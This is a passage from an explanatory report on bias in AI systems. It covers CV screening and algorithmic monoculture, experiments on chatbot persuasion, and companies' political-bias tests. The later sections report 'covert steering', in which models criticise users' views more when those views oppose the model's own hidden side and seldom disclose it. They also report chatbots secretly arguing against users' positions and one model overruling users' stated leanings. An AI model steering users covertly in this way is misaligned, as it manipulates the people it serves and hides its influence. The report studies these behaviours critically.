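The researchers then tested ChatGPT as a hiring tool. In June 2024 they had it write nearly 40,000 CVs for 54 occupations. Most were for applicants with a man's or a woman's name, and the names were matched for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. For the same occupation, ChatGPT made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average and gave them 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience. It then scored every CV out of 100. Older applicants scored higher, and age raised men's scores more than women's. Among the youngest applicants, women scored higher than men.

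The differences in score were small. With each additional year of age, men's scores gained about 0.04 points relative to women's, which comes to 1.2 points over 30 years. The average scores all fell in the nineties, so an employer who interviews only the highest scorers could reject someone over a single point, but that point makes no difference if the employer uses the scores only to screen out hopeless applications.

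Guilbeault and colleagues also tested whether biased material changes what people believe, using Google's image search rather than a language model. They assigned some of their 459 participants to find pictures of people in various occupations, and others to find pictures of unrelated things such as apples. Participants who picked a photograph of a woman guessed ages for people in the occupation that were 5.5 years lower, on average, than the guesses of participants who picked a man. Much of this gap probably reflects earlier beliefs, because participants chose their own pictures and some occupations employ more women. Even participants who searched for unrelated things guessed ages about 2.2 years lower for occupations they thought of as female. Searching for pictures of the occupation widened that gap by 0.8 years, which is a better estimate of the images' effect than the 5.5-year difference.

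In medicine, the systematic review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* found that 15 of the 16 studies that tested for gender bias detected it. That proportion may be high partly because studies that find bias are more likely to be published, and many of the models were old. In news writing, *Bias of AI-generated content* compared model-written articles with originals from The New York Times and Reuters. The balance of male and female words differed from the originals by 32 percentage points in GPT-2's articles and by 15 in ChatGPT's. So some kinds of bias have shrunk as models have improved, although prejudice against a dialect has persisted after tuning.

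### Ten employers and one screener

Deployment can also make errors worse by repeating them. Suppose a well-qualified woman applies to ten employers, each of which screens applications with its own software. Each program wrongly rejects 20 per cent of qualified applicants, and their errors are independent. The chance that all ten reject her is

0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001,

or about one in ten million. If all ten employers use the same program and it always gives the same verdict on the same CV, the chance is one in five. In both cases she can expect two wrongful rejections on average. With separate programs, she will almost certainly get through somewhere, whereas with a shared one she gets through everywhere or nowhere.

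Social bias makes this worse for some groups. If a shared program wrongly rejects 30 per cent of qualified applicants who write in a particular dialect, those applicants are shut out everywhere the program is used. If there were instead ten independent programs with the same error rate, only about one in 170,000 qualified applicants who write in that dialect would be rejected by all ten.

Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled it mathematically in 2021. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts, they showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each employer and still leave everyone worse off overall than independent, less consistent judges would. For many tasks, several equally accurate models also disagree about individual people. If every employer uses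 the same model, an applicant may therefore be rejected everywhere because of an arbitrary choice of software.

In practice, language models do not always give the same answer twice, so ten employers who share one may not reach identical verdicts. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how closely the errors of identical models coincided on yes-or-no forecasting questions. The correlation was 0.68, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. Ten copies of one model were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters, from the formula

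10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4.

The screeners' errors need only be partly correlated to cause trouble for the woman with ten applications. The table uses the beta-binomial, a standard statistical model of correlated errors, and keeps each screener's error rate at 20 per cent.

| Correlation between the screeners' errors | Chance that all ten wrongly reject her |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 1 in 10 million |
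| 0.1 | about 1 in 6,000 |
| 0.68 | about 1 in 13 |
| 1 | 1 in 5 |

A correlation of 0.1 would be hard to notice from inside any one company, but it makes total exclusion more than a thousand times as likely.

### How alike are different models?

Employers who buy models from different companies may still get many of the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with one time in three for random guessing. Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If that pattern continues, employers will have less variety to choose from as models improve.

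Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with 60 real CVs and 20 models. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants whom its model ranked highest. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have had no interview. When each firm picked a model at random, about 20 per cent had no interview. The researchers acknowledge that some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job. If every firm had used the same model for the same job, 75 per cent of applicants would have had no interview, because every firm would have interviewed the same quarter.

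These results concern interviews, and they changed when each firm had one job to fill. A firm whose first choice goes elsewhere moves down its list, so a shared model need not reduce the number of people hired. The people who were hired did best when every firm used the same model, because the top candidates received several offers and could choose between them. Employers did worst in that case, because they missed more of the applicants whom human raters had judged strongest. Sharing a model also reduced the benefit of sending more applications. When firms chose at random, someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who sent one, but only about twice as likely when firms shared a model. That helps people who have no time to apply widely, but it leaves someone whom the model underrates with little to gain from applying again.

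Raghavan has since questioned how researchers measure monoculture. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that models may agree because some questions are harder than others, just as two students who both fail the hardest questions in an exam have not necessarily copied from each other. Once the researchers allowed for difficulty, most of the excess agreement between models disappeared, and in some cases models agreed slightly less than expected.

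But the correction can also hide a real monoculture. Jo and colleagues had to infer which questions were hard from how many models got them wrong, so a blind spot that all the models share looks like a hard question. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed almost unrelated, and the correlation appeared only as they added models from other companies. The researchers conclude that they cannot yet tell which explanation is right.

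If every screening model misreads the unusual layout of her CV, the woman with ten applications gets no interview, whatever the cause. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy. More varied models would help if the fault comes from shared training data, but if her CV is difficult for any software, buying from ten different companies will not help and a person has to read it.

### From biased text to harm in the world

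A biased output denies someone a job only if an employer acts on it, and most of the evidence above doesn't show that happening. Hofmann's murder cases were hypothetical, and the CVs that ChatGPT scored belonged to imaginary people. By Weidinger and colleagues' 2023 standard, these are capability tests, which cannot establish harm by themselves. Solène Delecourt, who worked on the study of age and gender, claimed only that such distortions "could be widening gaps in the labor market" when she spoke to Walsh, who was writing for the University of California.

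The evidence also lacks a comparison with the people the models would replace. Probation officers and recruiters have prejudices too, and a model that slightly favours older men might still be fairer than the manager who used to read the applications. Companies also sometimes catch the problem. Amazon tried to build a program to rank CVs, and it learned from the company's past hiring to mark down applications that contained the word "women's". Engineers corrected that fault, but the program still favoured men, and Amazon abandoned the project. The case shows that software can easily pick up a prejudice, but also that an employer can stop using it before it does much damage.

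People who hold the sociotechnical view reply that harm of this kind is hard to see. Bender and colleagues point out that when a biased model classifies people, its operator and the people being classified may both fail to notice the bias. Applicants do not complain about a score they never saw, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the model is doing no harm. Realistic settings do not always reduce the bias either. In Kondapally's main tests, direct comparison made it worse. When the harm lies in how a text portrays people, it occurs as soon as someone reads a demeaning description of their own group, even if no decision follows.

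In at least one case, an institution acted on faulty output. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after automatic translation turned his Facebook post, which said "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew. The mistranslation did not necessarily reflect prejudice, but it shows how fluent machine output can lead to an arrest. Selbst and colleagues argue that when the stakes are this high, an institution should study a tool's possible effects before adopting it, rather than wait for victims to come forward.

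This reply is good where a model's output feeds directly into a decision. But the possibility of hidden harm is a reason to investigate, and doesn't show how much harm there is. The reply is weaker for the broader claim that biased text entrenches prejudice throughout society, because that also requires readers to absorb the prejudice and pass it on. Experiments on people who follow biased hiring advice test whether readers absorb it, and network models of opinion explore how they might pass it on.

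Records of real decisions would be the best evidence of direct harm. New York City requires companies to audit their hiring algorithms, but Kim and colleagues found little research on what happens when several firms use the same one. An algorithm could pass an audit at each of ten employers while rejecting the same qualified people at all of them.

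## The case that ordinary chatbots change few minds

A chatbot's political lean, unlike bias in a screening tool, does harm mainly by changing what people think. Political scientists have studied attempts at persuasion for decades and have mostly found small effects. Badouard (2026), in *« IA, dis-moi pour qui voter »* ("AI, tell me who to vote for"), traces this research to work by the sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld in the 1950s. In their account, the media influence most people indirectly. A few "opinion leaders" follow the news and discuss it with friends and relatives, who want to fit in with the people around them.

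Research on advertising also finds small effects. Aldahoul and colleagues cite estimates that the average campaign advertisement moved vote choice by 0.8 percentage points in the 2020 presidential race and by 2.3 points in less prominent races in 2018. Those estimates come from surveys taken immediately after people saw the advertisements, and such effects usually fade within days or weeks.

Sceptics see no reason to expect chatbots to change many minds. Simon argues in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that people distrust political messages and find reasons to discount information they dislike, and that every message competes with many others for their attention. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reviews the 2024 elections and concludes that traditional sources of influence overshadowed generative AI.

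A chatbot can also persuade only the people who talk to it. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), conversations with an AI and ordinary campaign messages each raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition by about 13 points when the researchers made sure that people received them. But a campaign can buy an advertisement that viewers cannot skip, whereas people have to choose to talk to a chatbot. This is a bigger problem for a campaign with its own chatbot than for the makers of assistants that people already use. Experiments can test whether those assistants change opinions without anyone steering them.

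### Forty-three models on the scales used for people

Aldahoul and colleagues first measured which positions 43 models expressed. They had the models vote on 1,221 bills from Congress, decide 1,749 Supreme Court cases and answer 46 survey questions that 60,000 Americans had also answered. They told each model to act as a legislator, a judge or a voter. They then used statistical methods to place models and people on scales, with those that gave similar answers close together. On the Supreme Court scale, every model was to the left of the moderate conservatives John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy.

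A model's average position often hid strong positions on single topics. The model Mistral Large gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing. Across all models and topics, about half the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and about 3 per cent were more conservative than the average strong Republican's.

Many voters who look moderate also hold a mixture of left-wing and right-wing opinions. To compare the two, the researchers scored each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, then calculated the variance. For someone who gives conservative answers to a share *p* of the questions, this is

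4*p*(1 − *p*),

which is 0 for a person who always takes the same side and 1 for an even split. The median voter scored 0.79, which means taking the less usual side on about 27 per cent of questions. The models averaged 0.60, or about 18 per cent, almost the same as strong partisans.

On survey questions, the models were more consistent than most voters. Their votes on bills and court cases were much more mixed, but the researchers point out that the text of a bill or case rarely makes clear which side is conservative. Some of the models' apparent moderation compared with members of Congress may therefore reflect guesswork more than centrism.

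### Three minutes with a chatbot

Because a model's average position across topics is a poor guide to its position on any one of them, the researchers chose different models for each topic. They recruited 1,523 Americans and showed each four policy proposals, on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each proposal, some participants talked to a model from the conservative or liberal end of the range on that topic, either steered or unsteered. Others talked to a model that presented both sides, or to no model. The unsteered models had instructions only to stay on topic and behave naturally. After three minutes, participants said whether they supported or opposed the proposal, which produced 6,072 answers.

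With unsteered models, the estimated shift towards the model's side was −0.2 percentage points. Steering added 10.6 points to that shift and worked in both political directions. The average across all conversations was only 3.5 points because it included those with unsteered models.

The study also found that interest in politics, news consumption and familiarity with language models made no reliable difference to how far people's views moved, although the minimal-effects tradition holds that mainly uninformed voters are open to persuasion. People's views did move less when a model argued against their own party. This fits the sceptics' claim that voters resist unwelcome messages, but it contradicted the researchers' prediction and their pilot study, so the finding needs to be replicated.

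### What the null result rules out

The main comparison for unsteered models divided the odds of a conservative answer after talking to the more conservative model by the odds after talking to the more liberal one. A ratio of 1 would mean the choice of model made no difference. The estimated odds ratio was 0.98 (95 per cent interval 0.82 to 1.17). The whole interval is below about 1.56, which the researchers had registered before collecting the data as the smallest ratio they would consider important.

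The paper's other results allow a rough conversion from odds ratios to points. The odds ratio for all conversations together was 1.48, which corresponded to the shift of 3.5 points. At the same rate, a ratio of 1.56 is a shift of about 4 points, and 1.17 is a shift of about 1.4 points. The experiment therefore gives good evidence against an effect of 4 points and fairly good evidence against one of 2. It cannot exclude an effect of 1 point, which is more than the average advertisement achieved in the 2020 presidential race.

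Nearly all models lean left, so the "conservative" model on a topic may only be less liberal than the other. If both moved people to the left by the same amount, comparing them would show no difference. The researchers also compared each group with people who had talked to the balanced model or to none, which could reveal such a shift. Those ratios were 0.97 and 0.99, and both intervals excluded a shift of the size registered as important. The result also did not depend on participants who let the timer run without typing anything, since leaving them out changed the ratio only to 1.02.

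The result applies to one short conversation and a yes-or-no answer, so someone who moved from strong to mild opposition would count as unmoved. The researchers also chose the models by their survey answers, and a model that picks a side when a survey forces it to may be more even-handed when a user asks for the pros and cons. The experiment shows that these unsteered conversations did not noticeably persuade people, but not how a clearly slanted answer would affect them.

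### Voters who talked about Biden and Trump

An earlier experiment seemed to show the opposite. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) studied 935 American voters in the spring and summer of 2024, when Joe Biden was still running against Donald Trump. In one group, 695 voters had five exchanges with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo. The other 240 wrote their thoughts on political questions without a model. Before and after, everyone divided 100 points between the two candidates to show how much they favoured each.

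All three models supported Biden in conversation without being told to, even with Trump supporters. Participants' average score for Biden rose from 50.8 to 52.4. After adjusting for starting positions, people who talked to a model ended 1.5 to 2.3 points closer to Biden than people who wrote alone, depending on the model. Trump supporters and undecided voters accounted for the shift. Biden supporters' scores did not change, and many had already given him all 100 points.

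The paper's best-known figure is larger. Biden's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points, a change of about 27 votes among 695 people. The researchers counted anyone who gave a candidate more than 50 points as a vote for that candidate, so an undecided person who moved from 50 to 51 added a whole vote to Biden's total. The average movement of one or two points is a better measure of how much people changed their minds.

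The models were not asked to persuade, but to make the conversation livelier, the researchers gave them a hidden instruction to lead the discussion, keep it on a comparison of Biden and Trump, and include their "own subjective thoughts" on the candidates' policies in every reply. Like the line in Grok's instructions about challenging mainstream narratives, the prompt named no side, but it brought out a lean that the models might not otherwise have shown. Most chatbot users don't get an unrequested opinion about a candidate in every reply.

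Another weakness is that the researchers recruited most of the control group on different days from the people who talked to a model. This makes the comparison less reliable than one between groups randomly assigned on the same day. Measuring everyone's preferences beforehand reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### A spoken conversation about feminism

A more recent experiment, *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), avoids both weaknesses and still finds an effect. It randomly assigned 616 people in the UK to talk aloud with GPT-4o about feminism or to record their own views without a model. Everyone rated feminism before and after, from 0 ("not far enough") to 10 ("too far"). One group talked to a model with no assigned stance, whose instructions covered little more than the topic, the length of its replies and keeping the conversation going.

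Compared with the people who spoke alone, this group moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough", with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.6. People who started further from that position moved more. When the researchers told the model to hold that feminism had not gone far enough, the shift was 0.96 points. When they told it to hold the opposite view, people moved 0.38 points the other way. The model also argued less well for that side, changing the subject more often and engaging less with what people had said.

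Participants whose chatbot had no assigned stance may have shifted because the model leans towards feminism and persuaded them. A polite ten-minute discussion of feminism with anyone might have had the same effect, which the experiment can't rule out because the control group had no conversation partner. Some participants may also have felt that approving of feminism was the more acceptable answer. The experiment covered only one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired.

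| | Aldahoul and colleagues | Potter and colleagues | Frantzi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Four areas of policy | Biden and Trump | Feminism |
| Instruction to models with no assigned side | Stay on topic, behave naturally | Give own thoughts on both candidates' policies in every reply | Keep the conversation going |
| Length | Three minutes | Five exchanges | About ten minutes |
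| Measure of opinion | Support or oppose, afterwards only | 100 points split between candidates, before and after | Scale from 0 to 10, before and after |
| Shift without an assigned side | None detected | 1.5 to 2.3 points towards Biden | 0.37 points towards "not far enough" |

The demand for opinions probably explains part of what Potter and colleagues found, but it cannot explain the result on feminism. Both positive studies used a finer measure of opinion, taken before and after the conversation. Such a measure can detect a small shift in someone who stays on the same side, which a choice between support and opposition would miss. The models' lean may also have been more obvious on feminism and the 2024 election than on a particular tax proposal. The conversations about feminism were also longer.

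The findings are therefore less contradictory than they look. The three experiments used different units, so their numbers cannot be compared directly, but none found a large shift from a model without an assigned side. Sceptics can reasonably say that such conversations change few minds, though not that the effect is zero.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In all three experiments, participants had to discuss a political subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) let participants choose their own subjects. The researchers built a chatbot service and had 3,160 registered voters from three American states use it for four weeks. Over the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against the user's position on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered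 a natural opening. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation shifted it by 0.36. When the researchers treated a payment of $1,500 a month as a ballot proposal, the hidden persuasion produced an equivalent shift of 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from chance, and the open conversation produced one of 21 points.

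Part of the reason is that the subject seldom came up. The researchers had chosen it because it connects easily with jobs and money, and they paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, but after five weeks only a third of the group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news summary and suggested economic questions on the home page, but 40 per cent still never encountered the subject.

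When the chatbot did raise basic income, it had little effect. It wrote a median of 54 words on the subject per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose usual topics gave it more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. The group also rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing to recommend it, so a company that tried this could lose customers.

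The experiment compared a steered model with an ordinary chatbot, so it cannot measure the influence of ordinary chatbots, which would have affected both groups and cancelled out. It does show how much a result can shrink outside a survey, in this case by a factor of ten. If the effect of an ordinary chatbot's lean shrinks as much, the small shifts in the earlier experiments would be close to zero in daily life. But the steered model made only brief, unprompted remarks about basic income, while an ordinary chatbot's lean can also appear when users bring up politics themselves and want a full answer, and it may extend to many subjects at once.

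### Influence that corrects false beliefs

Some influence is also welcome. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. The reduction lasted more than two months, as Potter and colleagues recount. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials of such conversations, in which belief fell by 0.45 standard deviations on average. In one follow-up, the conversations worked even when participants thought the AI was a person. Simon mentions other studies in which chatbots reduced worries about the HPV vaccine or increased support for action on climate change.

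These results are a good reason not to treat every change of opinion as harm. Someone who gives up a false belief after hearing accurate evidence is better off, and a rule that stopped chatbots from changing minds would prevent that too. This argument works best where the facts are clear, and is harder to apply to issues like taxes or abortion, where people disagree about values and regard the other side's corrections as propaganda.

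The studies also create a difficulty for sceptics, because a conversation designed to persuade believers in conspiracy theories moved them a good deal, even though they are supposed to be especially hard to persuade. The same ability can be used to promote false claims. Simon notes that in a large study of deliberate persuasion by the UK's AI Security Institute, some of the most persuasive models were among the least accurate. The sceptical case therefore depends on how ordinary chatbots behave and how people use them, rather than on any general human resistance to argument.

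### Small effects and close elections

Potter and colleagues reply that even a small effect matters because many elections are close, and Velez and colleagues accept that the effect they found could matter in a close race. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument depends on several assumptions.

Chatbots can affect an election only if enough voters discuss it with them. Only about 0.7 per cent of conversations on Velez's platform during the eight weeks concerned the 2026 midterm elections, and people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably those with the firmest views. If one voter in ten had a conversation that moved their opinion by one point, average opinion across all voters would move by a tenth of a point. The shifts must also run mostly in one direction. If chatbots tend to agree with their users, or rival models lean different ways, some of the shifts will cancel out. Rival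 campaigns, news and friends must also not undo the remaining shift before polling day.

The assumption about direction is the easiest to defend for American politics, since all the models that Aldahoul and colleagues compared with voters leaned Democratic. The hardest assumption to defend is that changes in opinion change votes. In the 2024 experiment, the average Trump supporter's score for Biden rose from 8.1 to 10.6 out of 100, and a person with either score would almost certainly still vote for Trump. Only the few people near the middle could change an election's result, and the experiment included just 66 who were exactly undecided.

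## Whether the models people use lean, and whether the lean reaches them

The argument about close elections assumes that the models people use lean one way. Recent tests have produced conflicting results. In June 2026 The Washington Post found that OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers to political questions. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 of all ChatGPT responses showed any sign of political bias. Grok scored 96 per cent for even-handedness in a test by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. But a later version of Grok told users that governments should not cancel student debt, whichever view the users said they leaned towards.

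The tests' results differ partly because they covered different versions of the models. The tests also used different methods: researchers can make a model choose a side, ask it to argue each side in turn, ask it for advice, or send it questions through real people's accounts. A model may lean in one of these situations but not another.

### Making a model choose

Many researchers give models a political questionnaire and require an answer to every item. This takes few resources and makes models easy to compare with each other or, as on the scales Aldahoul and colleagues built, with people. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites one study in which 25 of 26 models fell in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass, a popular online quiz. In another, most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums.

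A forced-choice test shows which side a model picks when it has to pick one. Most users don't force a choice, so they may never see which side the model would take. Some models also decline to take part in such tests. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots, and Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer.

The Washington Post's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) used open questions instead. A reporter asked models more than two dozen political questions, limited each answer to 30 words and noted whether it contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the share of answers that contained only left-leaning arguments: 80 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 70 for DeepSeek V4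 Pro, 43 for Claude Opus 4.8, 40 for Grok 4.3 and 7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Arya, a model that the right-wing network Gab advertises as conservative, the share was 50 per cent.

OpenAI and Google told the Post that they could not reproduce its findings, and Anthropic said that Claude normally has more space for context. Thirty words leave little room for a second argument, but the limit alone can't explain OpenAI's result, because Gemini gave both sides in 93 per cent of its answers under the same limit and Claude did so in 57 per cent. A bigger problem is that the scoring only makes sense if every question has two sides worth presenting. One of the questions was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, and only Gemini offered an argument in favour.

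Researchers can ask readers which answers seem slanted instead of deciding for themselves. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in popular models. According to Schaul, the study surveyed 10,000 Americans, who preferred neutral answers even to those that matched their own party's position. But these ratings measure how an answer seems to readers, and a reader who doesn't know the subject may miss what it leaves out.

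### The companies' own tests

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts, with five questions on each of 100 topics. The five range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, for example, the neutral question asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative one claims that the country is being invaded and asks why the army isn't dealing with it.

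The model GPT-5 thinking then graded each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without good reason. Scores ran from 0 to 1, with lower scores better. The worst scores for two older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias, charged questions produced more, and charged liberal questions produced the most.

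OpenAI estimated that fewer than one response in 10,000 was biased by applying the same grading to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic. Most of that traffic is not political. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the political share of several large collections of AI conversations in the low single digits. If 2 per cent of ChatGPT's responses are political, one biased response in 10,000 overall means one in 200 political ones. That is still far below the Post's 80 per cent, but the Post counted any answer with arguments from only one side, while OpenAI applied its own standard of objectivity. OpenAI also used one of the graded models as the grader.

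For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics to test whether models treat opposing requests alike. One prompt might take a Democratic point of view on healthcare, and the other a Republican one. A model scores badly if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. The scores for even-handedness were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok to 9 per cent for Llama. Opus 4.1 acknowledged the other side most often, in 46 per cent of its answers.

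Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading. To check it, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade some of the same pairs, and the two agreed on even-handedness 92 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for human graders in a similar exercise. They disagreed most about Llama. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but did not do what the user asked. The comparison between companies is also less reliable than it appears, because Anthropic ran its own models, Grok and Llama with their system prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini without, and acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably affect even-handedness. ChatGPT might therefore have scored better than GPT-5 did.

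Later results have changed little. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 per cent for Sonnet 4.6, and mentions a broader review with three outside organisations. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), last updated two weeks before the midterms, refers to the 2025 test but contains no new scores.

A high score on paired prompts suggests that a model will help people equally well with essays on either side of an issue. It is weaker evidence of how the model will respond when someone asks for help making up their mind, because a model that argues well for both sides may still give answers that lean towards one.

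### One question asked four ways

Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, separated these situations by asking the same models the same questions in different ways. They wrote or adapted 220 questions on which reasonable people disagree: 50 each on public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions and software engineering, and 20 on how far to trust AI. They tested six models without instructing them to favour a side.

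The researchers first asked each model six times which side it would take if it had to choose. They treated the answer as the model's own side, meaning only how it behaved in this test. They then used three other kinds of prompt in fresh conversations. In an advocacy prompt, the user asked for the strongest argument for a given side. In a hypothetical prompt, the user said that someone had asked them the question, said which way they leaned and asked for help thinking it through. An advice prompt was similar, except that the decision was the user's own. For example, the question "is it acceptable to stand up as soon as the plane lands?" became a message from someone whose plane had just landed.

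Two other models scored every reply from −4 to +4, where positive scores favour the side that the tested model had chosen. Each question then has two average scores: *a*, when the user leans towards the model's side, and *b*, when the user leans against it. From these the researchers calculated

influence of the model's side = (*a* + *b*) / 2

influence of the user's side = (*a* − *b*) / 2.

A model that always backs the user would score +4 and −4, so its own side would have an influence of 0 and the user's side an influence of 4. A model that always backs its own side would score +4 both times, so its own side would have an influence of 4 and the user's side an influence of 0.

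When asked for advocacy, all six models argued either side at close to full strength. The influence of the requested side averaged 3.87, while the model's own side had almost no influence. With hypothetical prompts, the models behaved very differently from one another. The table shows *a* and *b* for the policy questions, calculated from the published averages.

| Model | User leans towards the model's side | User leans against it | Replies with no verdict |
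|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 14B | +3.3 | −2.7 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | +3.1 | −2.6 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.9 | −2.6 | 5% |
| Grok 4.6 | +2.9 | +0.1 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +1.0 | −0.4 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | +0.7 | −0.6 | 88% |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly supported whatever view the user brought. Sonnet and Muse usually gave no verdict. Grok pressed its own view more than any other model. On student debt, for example, all its replies began with "No." But its average score of +0.1 shows it did not always do this. Since Grok almost always reached a verdict, an average so close to zero probably means it overruled the user on some questions and went along with them on others.

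Sonnet and Muse look alike in the table, but when they had to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73 per cent of the policy questions and Sonnet on 4 per cent. Yet across 282 replies on policy, Muse never stated a view as its own. A questionnaire would therefore have found a strong lean in Muse that people asking for help with a policy question would hardly ever see. This supports one explanation for why Aldahoul and colleagues found no persuasion by unsteered models, which is that the study chose those models based on their answers to survey questions.

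The advice prompts, in which the user had a decision to make, weakened the influence of the user's side by about half a point on average, but the influence of the model's own side stayed about the same.

### Criticism that depends on the model's own side

A model can also influence users by criticising some views more than others. Across all the subjects, 46 per cent of replies to hypothetical prompts one-sidedly criticised the user's position when the user leaned against the model's side, compared with 16 per cent when the user leaned towards it. The gap was even wider for one-sided praise of the view opposed to the user's, at 36 and 4 per cent respectively. All six models showed this gap.

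Of the replies that criticised the user's position, 85 per cent did not mention that the model had a view of its own. Sonnet was the exception, disclosing a view in 42 per cent of its critical replies. But it did not disclose one when the question was whether it is acceptable to ask friends how much rent they pay. It presented its replies to users on both sides as tests of their view, then moved both towards the answer it had itself chosen, that asking is generally fine.

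Pradhan and colleagues call this covert steering, but that description fits some replies better than others. A reply that begins "No, governments should not cancel student debt at scale" counts as undisclosed because Grok did not present the verdict as its own opinion. Any reader would notice the disagreement, though they might take the opinion for a fact. Some questions also have better answers than others. One moral dilemma concerned an executive who could secretly read a competitor's confidential plans, and most people would want a chatbot to argue against doing so. Users had asked for help thinking the question through, which invites some criticism. The gap between 46 and 16 per cent is more informative than either figure alone. If criticism depended only on the quality of the user's view, it would not follow the model's own choice so closely.

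These percentages combine all five subjects, so they are not estimates of political bias. The models' own positions had the least influence on policy questions and more than four times as much on moral questions. Companies publish tests of political bias, but the researchers could not find a similar test for moral advice.

The experiment has other limits. Models did all the scoring, and nobody has yet compared their scores with human judgements. Each kind of prompt had one fixed wording in English, every conversation was a single exchange, and every user stated a leaning, which real users may not do.

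### Reading a model's side from its internal activity

Three of the six models are open-weight, so anyone can download and examine them. Pradhan and colleagues trained linear probes on these models' activations, the long lists of numbers a model produces while it processes text. A linear probe predicts a yes-or-no fact from a weighted sum of these numbers, in this case whether the view in the prompt matched the model's own side.

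The probes did much better than chance on all three models. Ministral's replies on policy followed the user almost completely, but the probe still identified Ministral's own side with 88 per cent accuracy, against a baseline of 53 per cent. Probes trained on one kind of prompt or one subject also worked on the others.

A probe can find information that has no effect on what the model writes, so the researchers altered the activations to test whether this changed the replies. They calculated the average difference in activations between prompts that matched the model's side and prompts that opposed it. As the model wrote, they shifted its activations along that difference, away from its side. Qwen's average score on hypothetical prompts fell from +1.29 to −1.76, and Ministral's replies also reversed, but Muse's barely changed. A random shift of the same size did not have this effect. When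 the researchers repeated the intervention on advocacy prompts, the models still argued the side they had been given, so the signal seems to affect advice but not advocacy.

This is good evidence that a model can internally favour one side without its replies showing it, but it doesn't establish that models hold beliefs. The probe may partly detect something broader, such as how closely the model keeps to its usual assistant persona. The strongest shift garbled about half of Ministral's replies, and the researchers excluded the garbled ones. A shift half as strong left 96 per cent of replies readable and moved them in the same direction. GPT, Grok and Claude are not open-weight, so the researchers could not examine them this way.

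Ministral's hidden lean matters little to its users as long as its answers follow the users' own views. It matters more to auditors, because later training could change how much of that lean appears in the answers.

### Answers that depend on the user

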